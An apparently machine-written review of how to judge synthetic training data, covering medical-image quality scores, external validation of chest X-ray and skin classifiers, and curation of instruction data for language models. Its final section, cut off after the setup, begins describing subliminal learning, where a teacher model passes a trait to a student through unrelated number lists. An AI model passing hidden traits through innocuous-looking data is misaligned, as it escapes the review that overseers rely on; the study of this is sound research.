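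Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, found serious weaknesses in automatic scores meant to replace a radiologist. When they altered real brain scans in known ways, nearly all the scores they tried were insensitive to local changes in anatomy, such as a distorted tumour boundary. A generator that had merely memorised its training data could also score well on several of them, including FID.

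Deo and colleagues also report that the scores ranked generators differently from a "downstream" segmentation task, but that task ran an existing segmentation model on the synthetic images rather than training one on them. A second model estimated how well the first had segmented the images. Images that an existing model can segment easily may add nothing useful to another model's training, so this result is weak evidence about their training value.

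*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether scores for synthetic images predict their training value. It compares twelve scores with published results for 21 dataset variants, whose subjects range from factory parts and aircraft to crops and bowel polyps. Some scores compare the appearance of synthetic and real images, while others compare structure, for example by counting the points in a synthetic image that can be matched to points in a real one. The best appearance score had a correlation of 0.585 with model performance, and the best structural score had a correlation of 0.545. The higher figure accounts for about a third of the variation in performance, and with only 21 variants the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

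No measure was best in every case. Appearance mattered more where synthetic and real images differed in lighting or texture, and structure mattered more where they differed in viewpoint or pose. Bartkowiak and colleagues combined one measure of each kind in a formula, which reached a correlation of 0.834 on the same data they had used to fit it. When they fitted it to ten variants and tested it on the others, the median correlation was 0.755. When they fitted it to two families of datasets and tested it on the remaining five, the median fell to 0.529, and some combinations of families gave negative correlations.

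The formula can score a new dataset without any training runs, but only after its three parameters have been set using known results. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan would first have to train and test models on several synthetic datasets of its own.

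## Whether gains from synthetic images hold at new hospitals and in new populations

Most of the gains described so far come from tests on images from the same hospital or collection that supplied the training data. Published gains also tend to be modest. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies and found that adding synthetic images to real ones raised AUROC by a median of 4.0%. They judged only 38% of the studies to have a low risk of bias. In *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025), adding GAN-generated patients to small sets of brain MRI scans brought no benefit and sometimes did harm.

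A model's performance can drop far more at a new hospital than synthetic images usually raise it. *Radiomics*, a 2026 review of models that make predictions from numerical measurements of scans, reports that AUROC often falls by more than 0.15 on outside data. Developers had tested fewer than 30% of these models on any outside data.

An external test evaluates a model on data from a hospital that contributed no training data. The downstream gain at the original hospital is a poor guide to the gain at the new one, which can be smaller, larger or opposite in sign.

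### How the next hospital differs

Prevalence alone can reverse a gain. Suppose synthetic tumours raise a classifier's sensitivity by 10 points and lower its specificity by 2. If π is the share of patients who have a tumour, the change in accuracy in percentage points is

change = 10π − 2(1 − π)

The same classifier's accuracy rises by 4 points on a test set with equal numbers of tumour and healthy scans, but falls by 1.4 points at a clinic where 5% of patients have a tumour.

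Populations also differ in age, sex, skin tone and the diseases that occur together. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from two collections of chest X-rays. In CheXpert, from Stanford, about half the patients with collapsed lung tissue, consolidation or fluid in the lungs also have fluid around the lungs. In ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), most pairs of conditions overlap much less. A classifier trained at Stanford can therefore use fluid around the lungs as a shortcut for detecting the other three conditions, and a test at Stanford would not reveal this.

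Equipment varies widely too. The 1,800 real head scans that Kahaki and colleagues used for comparison came from machines by five manufacturers, with slices from less than 0.5 mm to more than 10 mm thick. In pathology, laboratories stain tissue differently, so the same cancer can appear in different colours.

A generator trained on data from only one hospital has no direct way to learn how another hospital's data differ. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) concludes that synthetic data cannot improve performance on a different target population unless it brings in information about that population from elsewhere. That information could come from another institution's data, a pretrained model or expert knowledge written into the generator. In SynthSeg, for example, the programmers used their knowledge that contrast varies between scanners and built that variation into the synthetic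 images.

### Generating the patients a dataset lacks

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to correct for missing patients by generating them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on labelled images from one source, plus unlabelled images if there are any. The model is given the diagnosis for each labelled image and, in some versions, the patient's sex or the hospital. For unlabelled images, zeros take the place of the diagnosis.
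2. Generate new images in which each disease is as common as in the real data, but each group of patients appears equally often. If 5% of cases are melanoma and 90% of patients are women, the synthetic set keeps the 5% but is half men.
3. Train a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images by minimising α · E_real[L] + (1 − α) · E_syn[L].

Here L measures the classifier's error on one image, and α is the share of training images that are real. The team chose the α that performed best on validation data, which was 0.5 for pathology, 0.25 for skin photographs and 0 for chest X-rays, where the classifier trained on synthetic images alone.

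The reasoning behind the second step holds only if images of patients of the same sex with the same disease look the same in the training data as in the target population. Equal sampling can therefore make up for a shortage of men, but not for a different camera or stain.

The comparisons were more careful than most in the previous section. For X-rays and skin, the comparison classifiers used different pretraining, ordinary augmentation or a training loss designed for imbalanced data. The skin experiments also included a classifier trained with oversampling. All the classifiers trained for the same number of steps. The team tuned the general settings on the baseline rather than on its own method, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

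| Task | Outside test | Measure | Gain over the baseline | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph nodes | A hospital with different staining | Accuracy | 48.5% | Relative |
| Five chest conditions | NIH X-rays | Average AUROC | 5.2% | Relative |
| High-risk skin cancers, most skewed training set | Australian patients | Sensitivity | 63.5% | Relative |

### Pathology and chest X-rays

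The journal version gives the pathology gain as 48.5%, but the preprint of the same paper (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) gives it as 7.7 percentage points. These figures cannot both describe a rise in accuracy from the same baseline. Half the test patches contain cancer, so guessing would be 50% accurate, and a relative rise of 48.5% from even that baseline would be about 24 points. The figures would agree if the 48.5% were a relative fall in errors, from about 16% to 8%, but the journal version does not describe it that way.

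Colour augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and hue of real patches, is a more useful comparison. Adding synthetic patches to it improved the result at the outside hospital by only 3.2%, so most of the gain over the baseline was available without a generator. Synthetic patches helped more where labels were scarce. At the training hospitals, a classifier with 1 to 10 labelled patches from two of the sites could match a baseline that had 1,000, though its generator had also trained on 1.8 million unlabelled patches.

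The X-ray experiment is a cleaner external test because the generator was trained only on CheXpert, with no NIH images, although its training data included X-rays with uncertain labels that the classifiers did not use. Average AUROC rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women fell by 0.031 (44.6%), which implies a fall from about 0.07 to 0.04. Gains varied widely between conditions. AUROC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but barely improved for collapsed lung tissue on the outside data.

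This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that synthetic data needs outside information. Ktena and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic images makes a classifier rely more on signs of disease and less on features specific to one source. As evidence, they compared classifiers' internal representations of skin images from different countries and found them 18.6% closer together with synthetic images than with ordinary augmentation. But RandAugment, a stronger kind of ordinary augmentation, brought them closer still without improving sensitivity to high-risk cancers in Australia, so closeness alone cannot explain the gain.

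### Skin photographs from three countries

The skin classifier was trained on labelled cases from Hawaii and California and had to choose among 27 conditions. The hardest outside test used 6,639 Australian images, which differed from the American data in several ways. For example, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma were the two most common conditions in the Australian images but were rare in the American data.

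The 63.5% comes from an extreme version of the experiment, in which the researchers cut the training data to at most 100 images of the less represented sex, men. In that setting, sensitivity to three high-risk cancers rose by 27.3% on American patients and 63.5% on Australian ones. The paper's summary table labels the 27.3% as relative, and the 63.5% comes from the same comparison. A rise from 20% to 33% would be about that large, and so would one from 50% to 82%, which would matter far more to patients. (The preprint lists a fourth high-risk condition, hives, yet gives the same two percentages.)

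Synthetic images were less useful with up to 1,000 images of men. Ktena and colleagues mention a minor decline in performance, which they think occurred because the classifier lost correlations that had helped it on familiar patients.

The larger problem is that the skin generator was trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, the two outside populations, so the result is weaker evidence about a hospital that supplied no training images. None of the other classifiers used those unlabelled images, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of generating images from the benefit of training on images from the new population. A semi-supervised classifier, which learns from unlabelled images directly, would have been a fairer comparison. The approach could still be practical, since a new hospital may be able to provide images long before anyone has time to label them.

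### What the dermatologists saw

Ktena and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate 488 synthetic skin images each, spread evenly over eight conditions. The dermatologists decided whether each image was good enough to diagnose, then gave up to three diagnoses.

| | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough to diagnose | 50.0% | Not reported |
| First diagnosis correct | 56.0% | 54.0% |
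| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 67.7% | 67.1% |

The accuracy figures for synthetic images cover only the images that the dermatologists considered diagnosable. On these, they did about as well as a larger group of 101 dermatologists had done on 789 real images. But only about 28% of all the synthetic images were both diagnosable and correctly identified at the first attempt. Real photographs can also be undiagnosable, for instance when they show the wrong part of the body, and the generator's training data included such photographs.

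The figures for real and synthetic images also use different standards for a correct answer. An answer about a synthetic image was correct if it matched the disease the researchers had requested, while an answer about a real image had to match the combined opinion of the other dermatologists who had seen it. The researchers chose real images on which most raters favoured the same disease.

On the expert view, a set is unfit for training if half its images cannot support a diagnosis. The classifier improved anyway, as the downstream view would predict. The ratings may still be useful, because the diagnosable half may have produced most of the improvement. Ktena and colleagues could have tested this by training one classifier on diagnosable images and another on an equal number of the rest, but they did not. They had fewer than 500 rated images, which is little to train on, but they could have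 labeled more by training a network to predict the dermatologists' verdicts, as Sun and colleagues did with a pathologist's.

The researchers think the synthetic images helped because they were unusually typical examples of each disease. Among more than 15,000 real training images, clinicians had confidently agreed on melanoma in only five, whereas the generator could produce as many clear melanomas as the team wanted. If so, dermatologists would be well placed to pick out the useful images, which gives some support to the expert view.

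### The same synthetic images, used in two ways

A later study of chest X-rays shows that testing at the hospital that supplied the training data can also underestimate the gains from synthetic images. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built RoentGen-v2, a successor to the generator in Wong's study. They trained it on about 68,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital. For each radiology report, they requested an image for every combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups, and ended up with 565,154 images. Software checked that each image matched the requested sex, race and approximate age, but did not check the disease.

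They then trained one classifier on a mixture of these synthetic X-rays and real ones. They trained another on the synthetic X-rays first and then on the real ones, which is called synthetic pretraining. The table gives the average AUROC across conditions.

| Test data | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (home hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
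| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing in more than half a million synthetic X-rays made no significant difference at the home hospital, but it produced gains of 0.030 to 0.035 on three of the four outside collections. A developer who tested only at the home hospital would have missed these gains and discarded the synthetic images. The relative gain on the NIH X-rays, 5.3%, is very close to the 5.2% that Ktena and colleagues found on NIH data with a different generator, although the two teams tested different sets of conditions.

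A classifier trained only on synthetic X-rays did worse than one trained on real X-rays at the home hospital (0.756 versus 0.772) but better on PadChest (0.753 versus 0.721). Synthetic-only classifiers needed at least 300,000 images to match or beat the real-only classifier on outside data, while the real-only classifier was trained on 66,000.

On VinDr, by contrast, mixing in the synthetic images added nothing, but pretraining on the same images raised AUROC by 0.042. So when an external test shows no gain, the cause may be how the images were used in training rather than the images themselves. Reviewers could not have predicted this difference by looking at the images, since they were the same in both cases.

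Across all five test sets, the average relative gain in AUROC was 2.7% from mixing and 6.5% from pretraining. The paper's abstract mislabels these as increases in accuracy. Moroianu and colleagues also report that a pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. That comparison understates how much real data was needed, because the generator had already been trained on nearly all 66,000.

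The comparison between recipes is also imperfect because the classifiers had different starting points. In Moroianu's study, the classifier with synthetic pretraining started from random weights, while the others started from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing real, synthetic and mixed data with the same starting model, training budget and amount of real data. The result therefore shows that synthetic pretraining worked better than the usual ImageNet start, but it doesn't show what synthetic images would add to a network that already had ImageNet pretraining and real data.

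### Quality scores and the ecological fallacy

García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) checked whether quality scores can predict the result of an external test. They worked in radiomics, where software reduces each scan to a row of measurements of shape, brightness and texture, so their synthetic data consists of rows of numbers rather than images. They applied three generators to 50 public datasets and compared five quality scores with the change in performance under external validation, as summarised in OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*.

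Across all results, better scores correlated moderately with better performance, but the correlation disappeared among results from any one generator. García-Hidalgo and colleagues call this an ecological fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about individual cases from a pattern that exists only between groups.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose three generators each produce synthetic data for three datasets:

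| Generator | Quality scores | Change in AUROC, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60 | −6, −5, −6 |
| B | 65, 70, 75 | −4, −3, −4 |
| C | 80, 85, 90 | −2, −1, −2 |

The correlation between score and change across all nine results is 0.91, but it comes entirely from the differences between generators A, B and C. Within any one generator the correlation is zero, so someone who already uses C can't use scores of 90 and 85 to choose between two of its datasets.

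The score correctly identifies C as the best of the three, but every model still does worse with C than with real data alone. In the study itself, choosing a generator by its quality score similarly gave worse results than training only on real data.

The study is a limited guide to medical images because it concerns tables of measurements. Its title also describes the external validation as simulated, so the study did not involve sending models to new hospitals. Because it tested automatic scores rather than experts, it provides evidence against using fidelity scores in place of a downstream test, but it doesn't provide evidence about radiologists' judgment.

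Earlier work in the same field was more encouraging. In *Overcoming data scarcity in radiomics/radiogenomics* (2024), synthetic measurements improved predictions of a gene mutation in patients with colorectal cancer. The test lesions came from the same group of 386 patients as the training lesions, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

### What a single outside hospital leaves open

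An external test can expose shortcuts that a test on data from the training source would miss, but its result applies only to the place tested. Moroianu and colleagues' mixed classifier showed a gain on CheXpert but none on VinDr, so testing on only one dataset would have given a result that depended on the choice.

An overall gain also doesn't show which groups of patients benefit. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that a model that treats groups equally where it was developed may not do so under distribution shift, so developers have to check fairness again at each site. Whether the gap between groups narrows can also depend on the measure. On PadChest, synthetic pretraining appeared to widen the AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by sex and age, from 0.295 to 0.315, though the confidence intervals overlap. But the gap in underdiagnosis,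 the rate at which the classifier reports no finding for a patient who has one, fell from 0.603 to 0.490. Clinicians are well placed to judge which gap matters more, which is a good reason to involve them even when the downstream results are strong.

Some groups cannot be evaluated because patient data are missing. More than 83% of the VinDr test patients had no recorded sex or age, so Moroianu and colleagues could not break down those results by sex or age. Ktena and colleagues had no race labels for the NIH X-rays. A group may also contain too few sick patients for a reliable result.

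Testing at a new hospital can also miss faulty labels. Software extracted the disease labels for Moroianu's training data from written radiology reports, and the team warns that some may be wrong. If an outside collection is labeled the same way, a classifier can score well on both by repeating the software's mistakes. Having radiologists relabel a sample of the outside cases would help reveal this.

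A hospital considering a classifier therefore needs some labelled cases of its own. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* treats a few hundred as a realistic number for validation, even where training would take thousands. Without local cases, nobody can reliably tell whether the synthetic data helps or harms performance at that hospital.

The hospital may also want to use those same cases for fine-tuning, which would leave fewer for the test. *Synthetic Data Supports Cancer Survival Model Transfer* describes models that learned to predict cancer survival from synthetic patient records. Without adjustment, these models generally did worse at a hospital than models trained only on that hospital's patients, but fine-tuning them on the hospital's data improved them in many of the settings tested.

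## Whether reviewers can pick out the instruction data that trains better language models

Instruction data consists of requests paired with responses, which developers use to train a language model to follow requests. It should be easier to review than medical scans, because a careful reader can often tell whether a response is right. On the expert view, a dataset full of wrong responses should produce a poor model, and having experts select or rewrite the examples should produce a better one. On the downstream view, a reader's opinion of the examples is a poor guide to what a model will learn from them. On the combined view, correcting errors should help, but only a test can show how much.

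### How Self-Instruct works

Many synthetic instruction datasets use some version of a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Instruct*. They started with GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but had no training in following requests, and had it write its own training data:

1. The team and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
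2. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six from the seed tasks and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and GPT-3 wrote new ones.
3. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks it picked the label first and wrote an input to match. Without this step, it favoured one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
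4. A program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned images, and examples with obvious faults, such as an output that repeated the input.
5. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining 52,445 instructions, which came with 82,439 examples.

The filters in the fourth step don't check whether answers are correct. One of the paper's authors, acting as the expert annotator, reviewed 200 randomly chosen examples to find out how many had correct answers.

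| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

A reviewer who accepted only fully valid examples would have rejected nearly half the dataset, but training GPT-3 on all of it worked well. The team tested the model on 119 unfamiliar language tasks and scored its answers by ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the training and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

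Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming, and the people who wrote them rated each model's answers. The Self-Instruct model's share of acceptable answers, including those with only minor errors, was 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001's.

### Why wrong answers can still teach

Before the training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have, so it would have scored badly even on questions it could answer. The 33-point gain in ROUGE-L therefore doesn't mean that it learned many new facts.

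Flawed examples can fix that problem. Suppose a training example asks for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". The answer is wrong, but it is short, addresses the question and then stops. Nearly all the examples teach this behaviour, whereas the factual errors differ from one example to the next. Wang and colleagues note that most of the flawed examples were partly correct or at least in the right format.

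The errors still hurt performance. When the team had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite all the outputs, the model trained on them did 10% better in the human evaluation, though some of that improvement may have come from better style rather than fewer mistakes. The reviewer was right that the outputs needed work, but rejecting the dataset for that reason would have been a mistake.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge during pretraining, and that instruction data mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough. In one experiment that fits this well, they added 30 conversations to a training set of 1,000 single exchanges, and the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

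### Experts who select or rewrite examples

The LIMA dataset, the best-known case for careful curation, contains 1,000 exchanges. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. People wrote nearly all of this data, so LIMA is a point of comparison for synthetic data.

The team fine-tuned one copy of a large model on LIMA and another on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated with the Self-Instruct approach. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts and tended to prefer the LIMA model's. In 43% of cases, they also judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's.

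However, LIMA differs from Alpaca in authorship, length and subject matter as well as in the care that went into it. Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering in a smaller experiment with 2,000 Stack Exchange answers. A model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 6, than one trained on unfiltered answers. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference. But the filter was a program rather than a panel of experts, and it used the votes of Stack Exchange users and dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person.

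In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested expert review more directly. Seventeen language experts, with an average of 11 years' experience, examined 6,000 Alpaca examples. They set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision and found faults in 46.8% of the rest. Revising those 2,301 faulty examples brought the total work to 129 person-days.

The researchers put the revised examples back into Alpaca, where they made up about 4% of the data, and trained a model on the result. They trained a second model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts' revisions, and used it to revise nearly the whole dataset. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat a reference answer, as judged by PandaLM, a language model made for such comparisons. Ties count as half a win.

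| Test set | Original Alpaca | With the experts' revisions | With CoachLM's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoachLM150 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| PandaLM170 | 62.6% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna80 | 38.8% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-Instruct252 | 53.8% | 55.0% | 76.0% |

The experts' revisions raised the win rate by 1.2 to 4 points, a respectable gain given how little of the data they changed, and the gain grew steadily as the researchers included more of the revisions. Three other experts, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored the original Alpaca model 58.6 out of 100 on average and the model trained on CoachLM's revisions 64.3.

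These results support the expert view, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting errors. Only 6.7% of the revised responses mainly needed corrections of fact or calculation, while 43.7% mainly needed more detail or explanation. CoachLM lengthened the average response from 44 words to 143. The three experts who rated the answers used the same criteria as the experts who had revised the data, and those criteria reward rich detail. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the model had learned the experts' preferences.

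The model used to make the revisions also mattered a great deal. When trained on all 2,301 expert revisions, a CoachLM built on LLaMA raised the win rate on CoachLM150 only to 49.3%, while one built on ChatGLM2 raised it to 56.7%. The 67.7% win rate came from training ChatGLM2 on only the most heavily revised 30%, the share that scored highest on that same test set. One evaluator also saw CoachLM accept an invented claim as fact and expand on it, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to copy expert judgment.

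### Selecting the longest responses

If experts mostly add detail, a developer might get a similar benefit by choosing examples that are already long. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They trained one Llama-2-7B model on these and another on LIMA. GPT-4 rated the first model's answers better 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's better 28.3% of the time, and the rest were ties.

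Training on the longest responses also worked better than training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated most highly. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest responses only 3.5 out of 5, so a developer who relied on its ratings would have discarded them.

GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, but that probably doesn't explain the win over LIMA, because the two models' answers were about equally long. People told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on the longest responses to one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71.0% of 425 judgments. But that study did not include LIMA, and LIMA did better than the longest responses with the larger Llama-2-13B, so neither dataset is clearly better.

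Simply choosing the longest responses can therefore compete with careful human selection, though the content of the examples still matters. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 improve the style, structure and detail of the 1,000 longest responses, the resulting models beat LIMA 59.9% to 20.2% on average across three base models.

### When the training settings decide the winner

The comparison between these two datasets led to the most serious objection to downstream validation, which is that the result depends on the researcher's training choices as well as on the data. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, found that researchers rarely justify these choices. In studies that trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, the number of passes through the data ranged from 3 to 15, and the batch size (examples per update) ranged from 8 to 128.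 The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, varied fivefold.

Moon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on the longest Alpaca responses under 16 settings, which combined two options each for the learning rate, the schedule for lowering it, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers on three sets of test prompts. Moon and colleagues list five settings that would let a researcher report that the longest responses are better data and two that would favor LIMA, even though the data, model and tests are the same.

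Training settings often mattered more than the data. On one set of 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA beat another trained on LIMA with different settings by 146 to 27, with 7 ties. The best settings for Llama-2-7B used 15 passes over the data, but most of the studies had stopped at three, so many published comparisons of datasets probably used undertrained models.

The best training settings also differ between models, so researchers can't use one recipe for all of them. The tenth setting lost to the first by 130 to 41 when Llama-2-7B was trained on the longest responses, but won by 107 to 58 when Mistral-7B was trained on the same data.

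Luck may account for some of the reversals. If two datasets were equally good and the three tests were independent, one dataset or the other would still lead on all three in about a quarter of the settings, or four out of 16. But all three tests use the same trained model, so a lucky or unlucky training run would affect every result and make a lead on all three more common.

Moon and colleagues still prefer downstream performance to judging data by reading it. In their view, data has little value if it trains a poor model, even if a person or an advanced model rates the data highly. They propose trying each dataset under several settings and comparing the datasets' best results. By that standard, the longest responses arguably beat LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had originally reported.

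Choosing the best of 16 results brings back the problem of tuning on the test set, which also affects tests of image classifiers. A sound protocol would therefore add a few safeguards to Moon's proposal:

1. Decide on the pool of settings before training, and use the same pool for every dataset.
2. Train on each dataset under every setting, with several random seeds.
3. Choose the best setting for each dataset on a set of validation prompts.
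4. Compare the chosen models once, on new prompts, and use more than one judge. In Moon's experiments, the verdicts of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, had a correlation of only 0.559.

Testing two datasets in 16 settings with three seeds each would take 96 training runs. That is feasible with 1,000 examples and a small model, but not with a very large one. A developer who can't do that many runs can still test both datasets under the recipe they intend to use. The result will hold for that recipe, which may be all the developer needs, but it won't show that one dataset is better in general.

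The objection therefore weakens published rankings of datasets more than it weakens downstream testing. It also does little to support expert review. If LIMA wins under some settings and loses under others, a reviewer who ranks the two datasets by reading them will be wrong for some of those settings.

### When raters mistake style for knowledge

Good training settings are not enough if the people or models judging the answers can't recognise a good one. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), is an early warning about this problem. Many developers were then training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that these models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained such models and had about 70 crowd workers compare them with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as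 good as ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a factual question set, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most training. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

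Although the broad set of ChatGPT's conversations had taught the model a style, a narrower set of synthetic data helped it with a particular task. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers that resembled Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27.

The same problem could affect the comparisons of LIMA, CoachLM and the longest responses, since they all rely heavily on which answers people or models prefer. Zhao and colleagues partly guarded against it by also testing factual knowledge and reasoning, where their models did about as well as or better than models trained on LIMA. Downstream tests of instruction data need questions with checkable answers. Where no answer key exists, they need raters who know the subject, so expert judgment is still useful even to someone who never reads the training data.

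### Generating and filtering data without reviewers

Newer methods automate much of the checking. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model study two seed questions, reason step by step, and then write a new question and its answer. A program then filtered the questions without human review. The model solved each one several times without seeing how it had been written, and the program kept the question only if the most common solution matched the original answer.

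The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, by reinforcement learning and tested it on mathematics and science questions with known answers.

| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s1k, a curated set | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2% |

The synthetic questions still had an advantage over s1k when the researchers cut them to the same number (54.2%). But the seed questions came from s1k, so the method still depended on earlier curation.

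Discarding two fifths of the questions improved the model, which may seem at odds with the success of Self-Instruct's flawed data. The likely reason is that the two kinds of training have different aims. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching the stored answer, so a wrong answer would have rewarded wrong reasoning. An example that answers "Sydney" can still teach a model how to reply, but it is harmful when the aim is to get the answer right. (Matching answers also can't rule out that harmless-looking data passes on some unwanted trait of the generator.)

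For open-ended requests, which have no stored answers, Yu and colleagues used a model's ratings to filter the data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 54.7 after training on the filtered synthetic requests and 50.7 after training on similarly filtered requests from real users. This comparison is weaker evidence than the mathematics results because it depends on language models as judges.

Other researchers have looked for simple measures that predict training value. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by each of four measures and divided them into thirds with equal amounts of text. They trained two models on each third of two datasets, for a total of 48 runs. The best predictor was the ratio of the response's length to the prompt's length. Similarity in meaning between prompt and response also predicted training value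 on one dataset, but on the other, models trained on the middle third did better than those trained on the top third. The middle third's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the examples with the highest length ratios.

A high ratio may help simply because a model learns mainly from the responses. If 800 of every 1,000 words are in responses, the model gets four times as much to learn from as it would with 200. The ratio has little to do with whether the responses are correct, and a reviewer judging one example at a time would have no reason to look for it.

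The study's two datasets are collections of existing language tasks rather than typical synthetic data, and each run used only one random seed and a tenth of the training examples. The main outcome was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, and the thirds barely differed when a language model judged the answers. Zhou and colleagues had found that perplexity could get worse while a model's answers got better, so direct tests of the answers are needed to confirm the result.

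### Where human calibration still won

The closest recent comparison between people and automation comes from search. An embedding model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers so a search engine can find the documents nearest to a query. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, trained such models on synthetic queries. They compared three versions of the generator's instructions for writing queries and labeling documents: the first draft, a version refined by language models after they checked trial outputs, and a version calibrated by a person.

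In one financial task, one query was whether paying extra on a mortgage would let the borrower postpone later payments. The labelling model rejected a document with an explanation of why it would not, because the document didn't help the borrower carry out the plan. The automatic process found the mistake and changed the labelling instructions to accept documents that answer the question, even if the answer is no. Together with better instructions for writing queries, this raised the search score on that task by 23.1%.

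Automatic refinement improved on the first draft in all six tasks. It beat human calibration in four, roughly matched it on database queries, and did worse at finding the theorem relevant to a problem. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this last task needs specialised judgment that a few examples and automatic feedback don't fully capture.

That explanation is plausible, but one of the paper's authors, who had training in advanced mathematics and computer science, did all the human calibration. That training may be why human calibration was most competitive on theorems and database queries. No financial expert calibrated the financial task, so the four wins show that automatic refinement can beat a capable generalist but don't show whether it can beat a specialist.

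## What language models learn from data that looks harmless

The reviewers in those studies judged how well the data taught a particular task, but a model can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. The expert view implies that a careful reader should be able to spot these in advance, since whatever a model learns in training comes from the examples. The downstream view implies that readers will miss some of them and that only a test of the trained model will show what it learned. The combined view implies that reading will catch definite errors and tests will catch the rest.

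### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
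2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keeps 10,000 of the rest.
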